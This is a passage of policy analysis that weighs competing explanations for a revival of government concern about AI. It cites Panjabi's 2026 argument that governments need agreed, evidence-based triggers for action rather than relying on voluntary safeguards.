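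The revival loosely supports the baseline explanation, since officials reacted to a real improvement in AI. It also fits the lab explanation, because the companies supplied both the models that alarmed officials and the briefings that followed. It gives weaker support to the network explanation, since the former officials and foundation-funded researchers had been making their case throughout 2025 with little effect.

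Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. Agreed triggers would tie the government's response more firmly to evidence by making officials decide in advance which results matter, whereas at present a disappointing laboratory trial and an impressive hacking test can lead to the same policy.
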